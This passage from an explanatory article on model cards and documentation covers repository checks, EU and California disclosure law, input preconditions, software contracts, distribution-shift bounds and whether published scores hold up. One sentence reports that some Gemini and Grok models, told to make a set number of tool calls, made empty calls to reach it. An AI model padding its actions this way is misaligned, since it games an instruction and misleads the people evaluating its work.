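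These tests show that users will get the same numbers as the contributor, but not that the numbers are right, because the contributor produces the example output by running the model. If the small firm's classifiers went through such a test, a publisher might submit "Third kettle this year, fantastic" with the output "satisfied", and a model that made this mistake every time would pass.

The zoo's format is also stricter than Hugging Face's about reported scores. Contributors who include an evaluation must state how many samples they tested and break the results down by factors such as cell type or image quality, or at least give an overall figure. They must also state whether the test data was used in training, is new but from the same source, or comes from an independent source, though they can answer that they don't know. A score on independent data is far more informative for a biologist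 with a different microscope than one on data from the original laboratory.

The format is less helpful on biases and risks. If a contributor leaves these fields blank, it fills them with general text, such as a warning that models may depend on a specific cell type. This warning is true of many models but gives no information about the one being documented, and readers may mistake it for the contributor's own. Only the field for technical limitations stays empty by default.

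Kipoi, a repository for models that make predictions from DNA, went further in checking that models kept working. In 2019 it held 2,073 models in 20 groups. Each model came with a data loader, a program that turns ordinary genome files into the numbers the model takes as input. One type of model took four numbers, one per letter of the genetic code, for each of 600 positions in the DNA. Kipoi tested each submission by installing the required software from scratch, running the data loader and the model, and checking that the predictions matched the expected ones. It repeated the tests every night across all the groups, which could reveal when an update to other software had broken a model.

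| Repository | What the publisher specifies | What the repository verifies | What remains unverified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Whatever metadata and text the publisher chooses | Form of the metadata, absence of known malware, benchmark scores with a "verified" badge | Intended uses, limitations and all other scores |
| BioImage Model Zoo | Example input and output, image format and size, licence, description | The model runs and reproduces the example output; a maintainer reviews the submission | Accuracy on other people's images |
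| Kipoi (2019) | Data loader, required software, shape of inputs and outputs, expected predictions | The whole process runs and reproduces the predictions, at submission and every night | Accuracy on other DNA data |

Hugging Face could hardly have a maintainer review every model, as the specialist repositories do, because publishers added about 3,100 models a day in 2025. The specialist repositories also benefit from hosting models that all take similar inputs, while Hugging Face hosts models for text, images, sound and much else. But every card could have an optional field for an example input and output, which would need no reviewer and would at least let users confirm that they had set a model up correctly.

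### A voluntary standard for what to release

Publishers can also follow standards that don't belong to any repository. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into three classes by how much their publishers release. It lists 17 components of a model's development, including datasets, training code, research papers and model cards. For each class, it specifies which components a publisher must release and under which open licences. An online tool helps people work out a model's class.

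White and colleagues distinguish completeness from openness, which publishers often confuse. A release is complete if all the components are available, and open if their licences let people use, study, change and share them freely. A model released only as weights under a very permissive licence is open but far from complete.

A high class is useful to someone choosing a model mainly because it means the training data and test code are available for checking the publisher's claims. It is a poor guide to suitability, since a completely open model can still be bad at sorting complaints. The framework also withholds the label "open" from models whose licences prohibit certain uses. White and colleagues classify BLOOM, a large language model from the BigScience project, as "source-available" because its licence is restrictive.

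### What the EU requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires some documentation for general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. A film-review classifier performs one task, so its publisher has no duties under this part of the Act, and neither do the publishers of the small firm's other two candidates.

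Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires publishers of general-purpose models (the Act calls them "providers") to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build the models into their own AI systems, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Under the timetable in the Act as adopted, these duties began in August 2025 for new models, while publishers of models already on the market had until August 2027 to comply.

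The information for other companies is the closest legal equivalent of a model card. Annex XII of the Act lists its minimum contents:

- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the kinds of systems it can go into
- the acceptable use policies and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- the architecture and number of parameters (roughly, the number of weights)
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
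- the software, tools and instructions needed to build the model into a system
- the type and origin of the training data and how the publisher selected it

Much of this list is about running the model. It covers preconditions that software can check, such as the maximum input size, better than many cards do. It has no entry for test results, either overall or by group. Article 53 separately requires the information to give companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, which would be hard to do without some results, but the Act lets the publisher decide which ones. The publisher also doesn't have to make the information public, so someone still choosing between models may never see it.

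Publishers of open-source models don't have to produce the technical documentation or the information for other companies if they use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption covers many publishers on model repositories. A company that pays for access to a closed model can therefore have a legal right to more documentation than one that downloads an open model, although it can't inspect the closed model's weights.

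In July 2025, the European Commission published a Code of Practice that publishers can sign to help show that they comply. Its transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form, which combines the items for the authorities with those for other companies and marks who should receive each one. Signing is voluntary, but publishers who don't sign still have the same duties and must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

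### Duties that depend on computing power

The Act also requires publishers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to test the models for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

As Chae and colleagues write, the EU and California require disclosure of safety risks mainly for models above thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. The EU's documentation duties under Article 53 are separate and also apply to general-purpose models below its threshold.

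Suppose a company trains a general-purpose language model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations and sells access to it. The model is below the systemic-risk threshold, but the company still has to produce the technical documentation and the Annex XII information. If it releases the same model under an open-source licence and meets the other conditions, it no longer has to produce either. If it then trains a successor with 2 × 10²⁵ operations and releases that openly too, it has to produce both for the successor, because the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The successor would still be well below California's threshold.

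### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. When they release a new model, or a substantially changed version of an old one, they must publish a transparency report on their website. The report must include the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the developer. A model card or system card that contains all this information can serve as the report.

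Unlike the Annex XII information, this report is public, and it must state the model's intended use. The Act doesn't specify how precise that statement must be, so a phrase as broad as "enterprise workflows", which Google uses in one of its cards, might well be enough.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Like much of Anthropic's system card, these summaries are about whether the company should have released the model, so they are of little use to a developer who wants to know how well the model reads invoices.

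| Document | Who must produce it | Who can see it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | Publishers of general-purpose models, unless the open-source exemption applies | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | The Commission can fine the publisher up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU information for other companies (Annex XII) | The same publishers | Companies that build the model into their own AI systems | The same fines; those companies can also complain to the AI Office |
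| EU summary of training content | All publishers of general-purpose models | Everyone | The same fines |
| California transparency report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Everyone | The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers with revenue above $500 million |
| California risk summaries | Developers above both thresholds | Everyone, apart from passages the developer may lawfully remove | The same penalty |

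Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission could impose these fines from August 2026, a year after the duties began. Neither law gives an ordinary user who finds an empty model card on Hugging Face a right to have it filled in. The user can ask a question on the model's Community tab, but the publisher does not have to answer.

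## Preconditions on a model's inputs and setting

The preconditions for relying on a pretrained model's stated behaviour fall into three layers:

- **Format** is the form of the data, including its type, size and preprocessing.
- **Domain** is what the data contains and where it comes from: the language, the population, the subject and the recording device.
- **Setting** is the circumstances of use, such as the lighting, whether a person reviews the output, and how much harm a mistake would do.

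A program can check nearly everything in the format layer. It can also check some of the domain layer, such as whether a message is in English, though it occasionally makes mistakes. Most conditions on the setting need human judgement.

### A card with usable conditions

PeopleNet is a model from the chip maker NVIDIA that finds people, bags and faces in images. Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, an audit of model cards, singled out its card as a rare good description of the inputs a model can handle. NVIDIA's *PeopleNet Model Card* still had these conditions in August 2026:

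| Layer | Condition | How a user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Colour image, 960 pixels wide and 544 high, with every value divided by 255 | With a program |
| Domain | Objects larger than 10 by 10 pixels | By calculation, from the camera's position and lens |
| Domain | At least 20 per cent of the object visible; for a person, head and shoulders visible or more than 60 per cent of the body | By looking at sample pictures |
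| Domain | No fish-eye lens and no moving camera | By asking whoever installed the camera |
| Setting | Good lighting | Partly with a program, but the card gives no minimum brightness |

NVIDIA's warning covers objects that are less than 20 per cent visible, which means more than 80 per cent hidden. Bhat and colleagues misreport this, writing that the model may fail when more than 20 per cent of an object is hidden. A reply in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Peoplenet accuracy based on person size in a given image*, quotes an earlier card with the same wording as NVIDIA's warning, so Bhat and colleagues probably misread it. A shopkeeper who relied on their audit might reject a camera because the counter hides customers' legs, which the card allows.

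The size limit is imprecise because the warning doesn't mention a frame size. In NVIDIA's labelling instructions for the training images, the 10-pixel minimum applies to a frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels. The model receives an image about half as wide and half as high, in which the same object would measure only about 5 pixels. A cautious user would therefore apply the limit to the smaller image, which is 960 pixels wide. A person half a metre wide fills 10 of those pixels at the distance where the camera's view is 48 metres across, and anyone further away may be too small. A program can't easily check this from the image, because it would have to find people before measuring them and may miss the ones who are too small.

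Some of PeopleNet's preconditions appear only in the card's description of the training data. About half the images came from indoor offices, and the camera was typically about 10 feet up, at a 45-degree angle, to suit convenience stores. This is a warning for anyone whose camera is at eye level, although NVIDIA doesn't list it as one. The card's limitations also leave out posture, which someone building a fall detector would need to know about before starting. In the forum thread *Training Trainable Peoplenet .tlt with Custom Human Images*, a developer reports that the model detects only people standing up, and the reply is that people lying down are "absolutely different" from the training data.

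Most of the conditions on the setting are on other pages. NVIDIA divides its cards into an overview and four subsections, on bias, explainability, privacy, and safety and security. The safety subsection of the *PeopleNet* card rules out safety-critical uses. Confusingly, the same subsection lists "Detecting presence of people in floor space" under "life-critical application".

The pages also differ on the domain. One subsection of NVIDIA's *PeopleNet* restates the 10-pixel limit as a warning about "very small and very large objects". Another describes video of people with different skin colours "in different geographic settings", but the overview states that most of the data is North American, which a shop in Lagos would want to know.

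### A card that names only a language

Suppose the small firm that sorts customer messages starts selling in the Netherlands and considers fine-tuning BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT from the University of Groningen. In the model's card, de Vries, van Cranenburgh and colleagues describe BERTje as a Dutch pretrained model, show how to load it and report benchmark scores. They don't mention the type of text or style of writing it suits, its intended uses or its limits.

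Bhat and colleagues used the card for GroNLP's *bert-base-dutch-cased* as their example of a vague description. Nobody had improved it by March 2025, when the model's file list showed that the last edit was more than three years old. The card's one clear precondition is about format. The vocabulary changed in 2021, so people using an older fine-tuned version may have to load the old vocabulary.

The firm can find out much more from the research paper that the card links to, also called *BERTje*. De Vries and colleagues (2019) list about 12 gigabytes of training text: 4.4 gigabytes of novels, 4.0 of news, 2.2 from a mixed reference collection and 1.5 from Wikipedia. They removed chats and tweets from the mixed collection because of concerns about quality.

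Many customer messages resemble chats more than novels, which gives the firm a specific reason to be cautious about BERTje. It needn't rule the model out, because fine-tuning on its own messages may make up for the difference. After fine-tuning on Dutch book reviews, BERTje correctly labelled 93.0 per cent of the test reviews as positive or negative. But book reviewers probably write more carefully than customers writing about a late parcel.

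The card could have included this information in a few words. *RobBERTje* (2022), a paper on a rival family of models, describes BERTje's training data as "selected formal Dutch text". Language alone doesn't distinguish BERTje from MedRoBERTa.nl, a similar Dutch model. According to *Detection of Adverse Drug Events in Dutch clinical free text documents* (2025), MedRoBERTa.nl was trained on nearly 10 million hospital notes and is meant for medical text.

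### Rewriting a vague line

Suppose a publisher describes an English complaint classifier as "suitable for short customer messages". The firm can't tell how short a message must be, or whether an automatic out-of-office reply counts as a customer message. The publisher could replace the line with conditions like these (the numbers are only illustrations):

| Layer | Condition | Who or what checks it |
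|---|---|---|
| Format | Plain text of 3 to 512 tokens | A program counts the tokens |
| Domain | A language detector gives English a probability of at least 0.9 | A program, with some mistakes |
| Domain | At least 95 of every 100 messages come from customers writing about a product, order or delivery | Staff read a random sample each month |
| Setting | Messages that mention fire, smoke or injury go straight to a person | A program searches for the words |
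| Setting | Staff read every message within one working day, whatever its label | A manager checks the records |

*Kernel Contracts* (2026), a proposal for specifying the low-level routines that do a model's arithmetic on different chips, includes a useful test for such conditions. A contract is testable only if somebody can produce one routine that satisfies it and another that violates it but still passes basic tests.

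A publisher could do something similar with messages. A 600-token message looks ordinary but clearly breaks the first condition in the table. No message clearly breaks the condition "short", because "short" has no defined limit.

A testable condition can still be wrong. The publisher would need results to justify each number, such as a rise in errors on messages of fewer than three tokens. Even well-chosen conditions will let some difficult inputs through. The sarcastic message about the third kettle would pass every check on format and domain, but a model may still label it as satisfied. Excluding sarcasm would require someone to recognise it first. The conditions on the setting limit the damage. If staff read every message within a day, the mistake only delays the complaint.

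### What a signature can check

A signature is a machine-readable list of a model's inputs and outputs, with the data type and dimensions of each. Software can check the data against this list before running the model.

PeopleNet takes an array of numbers with dimensions N × 3 × 544 × 960, which are the number of images, the number of colour channels, the height and the width. After software processes the network's raw output, each detected object has a label, four numbers that define a box around it, and a confidence score.

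NVIDIA's *PeopleNet AMR*, a related model, takes an input of N × 480 × 640 × 3, with the channels last. It returns a mask the size of the image, with 1 for each pixel that shows a person and 0 for the rest. A program can tell from the signatures that the two models aren't interchangeable, although both find people in colour images.

Mistakes in format are common, and some are hard to notice. In *What Kinds of Contracts Do ML APIs Need?*, Khairunnesa, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) collected 413 rules for using machine-learning libraries from posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. Most of the rules restrict a single setting or require the programmer to call functions in a certain order. One requires the setting for the position of the colour channels to match the image data. Khairunnesa and colleagues point out that breaking a rule can slow the program or produce invalid results without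 crashing it.

A signature can't catch every mistake of this kind. If a developer swaps an image's red and blue channels, the array still has the right type, dimensions and range of values. Tabular data has the same problem. In *Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment*, Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues (2024) prepared a set of bank records for models that expected 28 columns. The standard preprocessing produced several extra columns, which they dropped to make the data fit. The models would have accepted any 28 columns of numbers, so a useful signature needs to name each column and specify the order.

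An input can also match the signature but come from the wrong domain. In the forum thread *PeopleNet v1.0 unpruned model shows very bad results on COCO dataset*, a developer describes resizing 1,800 pictures from COCO, a general collection of photographs, to 960 by 544 pixels. An early version of PeopleNet found only 48.6 per cent of the people in them. About 30 per cent of its detections were wrong, and it labelled some horses, elephants and vegetables as people. The resizing and the developer's settings may explain some of the errors. But everyday photographs also look very different from pictures taken by a camera above a shop floor, and the signature doesn't specify which kind of picture the model needs.

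*MLGuard*, the 2023 proposal for contracts with probabilities, gives the example of a model that detects epileptic seizures. The model will return an answer for any recording of brain activity with the right type and dimensions, even if the electrodes were placed differently than in the training data, or if the patient is a child and the training data came from adults.

### Calculating a precondition from the weights

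Publishers usually test a model to find out where it works. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, try to calculate this from the model's weights instead. Their tool, DeepInfer, starts from the desired output and works backwards through the network. It adapts a method that the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra developed for finding an ordinary program's weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on the input that guarantees the desired output.

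A network with a single input, *x*, shows how the method works. The network calculates *z* = 2*x* + 1 and then applies the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

1. **Choose the output condition.** Ahmed and colleagues use 0.95 or higher.
2. **Undo the sigmoid.** The output is at least 0.95 when *z* is at least ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94.
3. **Undo the weights.** 2*x* + 1 is at least 2.94 when *x* is at least 0.97.
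4. **Repeat for earlier layers.** In a deeper network, the condition on one layer's input becomes the output condition for the layer before it, until the calculation reaches the original input.

The result is a limit on each input feature, such as a patient's age or blood glucose.

With several inputs, the calculation is no longer exact. Suppose a layer calculates *a* − *b*, and the result must be at least 1. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this, and separate limits on *a* and *b* can't describe them all. DeepInfer uses a least-squares approximation, which here gives *a* ≥ 0.5 and *b* ≥ −0.5. But *a* = 1 and *b* = 3 satisfy both limits even though *a* − *b* is −2.

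The rules printed in the paper also subtract the layer's constant term at the wrong point. In the single-input example, they would give a limit of 0.47 instead of the correct 0.97. DeepInfer's limits are therefore rules of thumb and lack the guarantee that a weakest precondition normally provides.

DeepInfer can accept an input that breaks a limit. For each feature, it counts how often validation data breaks the limit, and it uses the average count as a threshold. It then counts the violations in the new data. Broadly, it classifies the model's prediction as correct if most features are at or below the threshold, incorrect if most are above it, and uncertain if there is a tie.

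Only the first part of this process needs the weights. A publisher could calculate the limits and the threshold once and put them in the card. For a diabetes model with eight features, they would fit in a short table. A user could then check new data without the weights and without running the network. This would particularly help a clinic that can only use a model through a paid online service.

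### How well the calculated conditions work

Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks and four datasets from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions. The datasets cover diabetes (8 features), house prices (10), German credit risk (22) and bank customers (28). The researchers compared DeepInfer with SelfChecker, an earlier tool that uses the activity in a network's inner layers to compare new inputs with the training data.

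For the more accurate models, they report a recall of 0.98 for DeepInfer and 0.59 for SelfChecker. The F-1 scores, which combine recall and precision, were 0.84 and 0.52. DeepInfer was also 3.27 times as fast, taking on average between 0.66 and 3.46 seconds per dataset. (The paper's headline figure of 0.22 seconds is really the average ratio of running time to training time.)

High recall alone is weak evidence that DeepInfer works, because recall here is the share of the model's correct predictions that DeepInfer accepts. A tool that accepted every prediction would score a perfect 1. For one of the diabetes models, DeepInfer accepted 118 of the 119 correct predictions and 33 of the 34 wrong ones, so it was almost useless as a warning system for that model.

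Ahmed and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.88 between the number of violations and the number of wrong predictions. But the test sets ranged from 153 to 2,116 records, and larger sets tend to have more of both, which may explain much of the correlation.

Pinconschi and colleagues tried to reproduce DeepInfer's results. Two of the four researchers had helped develop Prophecy, a competing tool, but the team consulted DeepInfer's developers and published its code. They matched the original counts for the diabetes and house-price models but not for the bank and credit models. They couldn't reliably reproduce the table that the 0.98 and 0.84 came from.

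The DeepInfer paper compares the tool with SelfChecker and Prophecy on a measure that runs from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. On the tabular data, DeepInfer averaged 0.41, SelfChecker 0.33 and Prophecy 0.31. For three of the 29 models, DeepInfer accepted every prediction. The averages are uncertain because the paper's tables give inconsistent counts of the models' wrong predictions. One house-price model has 22 in one table and 81 in another. The comparison is some evidence that DeepInfer does better than guessing, but not enough for a clinic to rely on its verdict on a prediction for a single patient.

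The method also has rules only for fully connected layers, in which every value feeds into every neuron of the next layer, and Ahmed and colleagues tested it only on numerical features. When Pinconschi and colleagues gave DeepInfer images, it stopped with an error about their dimensions. They got it to work by calculating the conditions at an inner layer of the network. To check such conditions, a user has to run at least part of the network, and so needs the weights.

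### Conditions inside the network

*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a working tool of the same name that is designed to place conditions on a network's inner layers and can also monitor a model in use. The tool runs a set of inputs through the network, records which neurons are active in a chosen layer, and looks for patterns that go with a particular output. It then uses a solver, a program that searches for a proof or a counterexample, to test whether a pattern always leads to that output. If the proof fails, the tool shrinks the region that the pattern covers and tries again, if necessary until the region contains a single known example.

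Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate Prophecy on a network that classifies handwritten digits. One of Prophecy's rules for the digit 2 was right for 94.66 per cent of the test images that matched it, but covered only 18.44 per cent of the relevant images. A rule for the digit 5 was right for every test image that matched it and covered 78.18 per cent of the relevant images. The network may still correctly classify an image that doesn't match a rule.

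These rules are far more precise than a phrase like "clear handwriting", but they would mean little to a person reading a model card, because a typical rule requires certain numbered neurons to be on and others off. Users need the model's weights to check a rule, and whoever derives the rules also needs representative data.

### Contracts that software enforces

A contract wrapper is software that surrounds a model, checks the model's conditions each time it runs, and responds if one fails. *MLGuard* includes a sample contract for the seizure detector. If a recording doesn't match the specified format, the wrapper stops with an error. It logs a warning if the recordings appear to differ statistically from the training data, with at least 95 per cent confidence. It also checks that the output probabilities add up to one.

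*MLGuard* is a four-page proposal that contains only the sample contract and the design. The prototype, experiments and industry trials were still plans. The statistical check would also need a second trained model, which could make its own mistakes.

*Data-aware Static Analysis*, a later paper, describes a tool that checks data against contracts before a developer trains a model. Each contract names a library function, the settings under which the rule applies, and code that tests the data. If the developer's program rescales the data first, the tool tests the rescaled values. The tool would catch a mistake during development but not an unusual message that arrives once the model is in use.

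*MAS-Lab* (2026) extends contracts to the setting. It is a framework for systems in which several AI agents work together, and it checks their declared requirements before, during and after a run. In its trip-planner example, one agent is limited to $0.50 and 4,000 tokens. Contracts can also cover content filters and approvals.

A program can check some conditions on the setting if it controls the relevant step. For example, the small firm's software could require a member of staff to open a message labelled "satisfied" before it is closed, but it couldn't check whether that person had read the message properly.

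The firm also has to keep the contract up to date. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda for machines such as robots and vehicles, recommends giving contracts version numbers and revising them as the model, the training data, the area of use and the evidence from operation change. It suggests that large AI models could draft the contracts, but it does not rely on them to confirm that a contract is right. If the firm replaced its classifier or began selling kettles in another country, it would have to review its conditions even if every message still had the correct format.

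## What a reported score promises about a model's outputs

As a postcondition, the film-review classifier's accuracy of 91.3 per cent means that the model should correctly label about 91 in 100 sentences across many new ones from the same source. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe a test on held-back data as a contract of this kind, covering a model's "aggregate performance" on future data from the same distribution. A distribution here is the full range of cases, each an input with its correct label, and how often each occurs.

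The reported score describes only the model's average performance, so the errors may be concentrated in one kind of sentence. If 5 per cent of the test sentences were sarcastic, the model could misread every one of them and still score 91.3 per cent.

### When the inputs change

A user's data rarely has the same distribution as the publisher's test data. This difference, called distribution shift, can change an average score only up to a mathematical limit.

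Call the test distribution P and the distribution in deployment Q. Give each case *z* a loss *L*(*z*) between 0 and 1. For a classifier, the loss can be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one, which makes the expected loss the same as the error rate. The total variation distance between P and Q is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible cases:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |Q(*z*) − P(*z*)|

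The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. The expected loss can't change by more than this distance, for the following reasons:

1. The change in expected loss is Σ *L*(*z*) × [Q(*z*) − P(*z*)].
2. The probabilities in each distribution add up to 1, so the differences in the brackets add up to 0. Subtracting ½ from every loss therefore leaves the total unchanged, and the change equals Σ [*L*(*z*) − ½] × [Q(*z*) − P(*z*)].
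3. Every loss is between 0 and 1, so *L*(*z*) − ½ is between −½ and ½. The total is therefore at most ½ Σ |Q(*z*) − P(*z*)|, which is the total variation distance.
4. Swapping P and Q gives the same limit in the other direction.

*Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (2020) uses these steps in a proof for any bounded loss, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) states the version for values between 0 and 1.

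Suppose 10 per cent of the test messages and 30 per cent of the small firm's messages are sarcastic, and the messages are otherwise alike. The total variation distance between the two distributions is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2. A model with a true accuracy of 91.3 per cent on the test distribution will therefore be at least 71.3 per cent accurate on the firm's messages. The actual fall may be much smaller than 20 percentage points. If the model is right on 95 per cent of plain messages and 58 per cent of sarcastic ones, its accuracy falls from 91.3 to 83.9 per cent.

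Users can seldom calculate this limit because they can't measure the distance. They would need the correct label for each of their own messages as well as the text. They would also need enough data to estimate how often each possible message occurs, and people rarely write the same message twice. Two samples of 1,000 messages from one inbox might share almost no messages, so a direct count would put the distance near 1 when it is really 0. Users also can't collect the messages they will receive next year, which the model may have to handle.

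It is easier to show that the distance is large. The firm could train a program to tell the publisher's test sentences from its own messages, using equal numbers of each. If the program is right 80 per cent of the time on new examples, the distance is at least 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. A program could probably tell film reviews from messages about parcels almost every time. The distance would then be close to 1, and the limit would allow almost any accuracy. If the program failed, the firm couldn't conclude that the distance was small, since a better program might succeed.

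Some researchers split the shift into a change in the inputs and a change in how inputs relate to labels. This split doesn't help if the firm's messages are of a kind that never occurs in the test. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the second change is then undefined, because the test distribution doesn't determine the labels of inputs it never produces.

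### When complaints are rare

The limit applies to averages over all cases, such as accuracy. Precision is a ratio and can fall further. Suppose a classifier flags 90 per cent of complaints (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other messages (its false positive rate). The publisher tests it on 1,000 messages, half of them complaints. The firm then runs it on 1,000 messages, 5 per cent of them complaints.

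| | Publisher's test | Firm's messages |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 500 | 50 |
| Other messages | 500 | 950 |
| Complaints flagged | 450 | 45 |
| Other messages flagged | 50 | 95 |
| Precision | 450 of 500, or 90% | 45 of 140, or about 32% |

At the firm, about two in three flagged messages are not complaints. The model is no worse than before, with 90 per cent accuracy in both columns. Precision has fallen by 58 percentage points even though the total variation distance between the test messages and the firm's is only 0.45, assuming complaints and other messages are each of the same kind as in the test.

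Users can repeat this calculation with their own share of positive cases. If *s* is the sensitivity, *f* the false positive rate and *p* the share of positives,

precision = *s* × *p* / (*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The formula assumes that *s* and *f* stay the same, but they may change if the firm's complaints are harder to recognise than those in the test. The smile detector's published false discovery rate, which is 1 minus its precision, applies only to collections with about the same share of smiling faces as the celebrity photographs in the test.

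### How many cases lie behind a score

A score is also uncertain because the test includes only a sample of cases. If a model gets a share *a* of *n* randomly chosen cases right, the 95 per cent margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(*a* × (1 − *a*) / *n*)

An accuracy of 90 per cent on 400 cases has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. If 40 of those cases are messages from older customers and the model is also right on 90 per cent of them, the margin for that group is 9.3 points. The formula is rough for a group this small, and the more accurate Wilson interval gives a range of about 77 to 96 per cent. To reduce the group's margin to about 3 points, the publisher would have to test 400 messages from older customers.

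Scores for individual groups are therefore less certain than the overall score. Suppose the model gets 36 of 40 messages right for one group and 32 of 40 for another. The gap is 10 points, but its margin of error is about 15 points, so the two groups could easily have the same true accuracy. A publisher who reports 95 per cent ranges for twenty groups should also expect about one range to miss the true value. According to *Same Model, Different People* (2026), Cherian and Candès have developed a fairness-audit method that bounds the gaps for all groups at once.

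### The numbers a user needs

A user can redo these calculations only if the card includes:

- the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, at a stated threshold
- the same four numbers for each group
- where the test cases came from, and whether the publisher changed the share of positives
- the preprocessing, prompts and other settings of the test

The four counts are enough to calculate accuracy, sensitivity, the false positive rate, precision and the margins of error. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since at the firm a program that never flagged anything would be 95 per cent accurate. An F1 score isn't enough either, because many different sets of counts give the same score.

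Mitchell and colleagues also encouraged publishers to report results on several datasets, which would give users some idea of how much a score varies between sources. For general-purpose models, *EvalCards* (2025) recommends naming the benchmark, the metric and the prompting method for each score. If a model accepts both images and text, the publisher should state whether the test included both.

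### Do published scores hold up?

Models with the same name can have different scores. In *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks*, Montes, Peerapatanapokin and colleagues (2022) compared the published accuracies of 36 image-classification designs that appeared in at least two of four collections: TensorFlow Model Garden, ONNX Model Zoo, Torchvision and Keras Applications. They did not rerun the tests. All the accuracies were for ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs with 50,000 validation images.

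For 12 of the 35 designs with a comparable accuracy, the highest and lowest reported figures differed by more than 0.96 percentage points. The ten largest gaps were between 1.23 and 2.62 points. Keras reported 76.6 per cent for ResNet V1 152, and Torchvision reported 78.31. The difference is about 855 images, far more than sampling error would explain. Torchvision's smaller ResNet V1 101 also scored higher than the Keras model, at 77.37 per cent.

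Some of the models differed from the architectures their names implied. Torchvision's SqueezeNet 1.0 needed 2.31 times as many arithmetic operations as ONNX's, apparently because ONNX had supplied version 1.1 under the older name. Torchvision's AlexNet had 64 filters in its first layer, while the original paper describes 96. A user who took the weights from a collection and the accuracy from the research paper could be relying on a score measured on a different network.

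Small differences in preparing the input can also change a score. *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) described checking hundreds of shared models against their owners' figures. Failing to crop the images to the centre changed accuracy by 1.45 to 7.5 percentage points.

The same problem still affected embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search, in 2025. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes how a leaderboard for these models replaced the scores in Hugging Face model cards with verified ones. Some models needed the word "query:" or "passage:" in front of each text, and others needed different prompts for different tasks. The BGE models appeared to do much worse than reported until the leaderboard's software could add prefixes. Their published scores had been correct, but only for people who used the prefixes.

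The most favourable evidence comes from large language models that write code. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran models from seven families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Qwen, on four coding benchmarks. They ran each model five times on the full benchmark and compared the share of tasks it solved with the publisher's figure. Their results matched or beat 61 of 66 published figures, of which 44 were within the new result's 95 per cent range and 17 were below it. The other 5 published figures were above the range.

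Four of the five shortfalls were on SWE-Bench-Pro. That benchmark's public files include later versions of the code, where a model can find the answer. Gupta and colleagues estimate that this leak raises the affected models' scores by up to 6.9 per cent, so it may account for some of the gap.

A developer might not reproduce a model's published scores. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs built their own harness, the software through which a model edits files and runs commands, and adapted parts of it to each model family. Claude models did better when told to make a certain number of tool calls, but Gemini and Grok models given the same instruction often made empty calls to reach the number. On another benchmark, removing the limits on time and memory raised scores by roughly 5 to 10 per cent. The team could mostly reach the published scores, but only with a suitable harness and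 the right limits.

The evidence for small classifiers is less encouraging. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) tested the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. About 60 per cent had no published score, and almost none had a card that identified the test data. The study therefore ran the models on public sets of tweets, Amazon reviews and financial news, and compared published scores with results on data from a similar field. About 88 per cent of the models with a usable published score scored lower than published.

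Kadasi and colleagues didn't repeat the publishers' tests, so their experiment can't establish their conclusion that 88 per cent of publishers overstate their models' performance. A model's score can be higher on one dataset than on another even when both scores are reported accurately. One of their examples of a popular model that generalises poorly is german-sentiment-bert, which came 266th on a set of English tweets, but a German model would be expected to do poorly on English text.

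The models averaged an F1 score of 0.41 on 1,000 new Reddit comments, mostly about politics, compared with 0.74 for the scores in the cards. Part of this drop probably comes from the labels, since the four students who labelled the comments agreed only moderately (0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The two averages also seem to cover different sets of models, because many of the 500 models had no published score. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason for the small firm not to expect a model to match its card's score on the firm's own informal messages.

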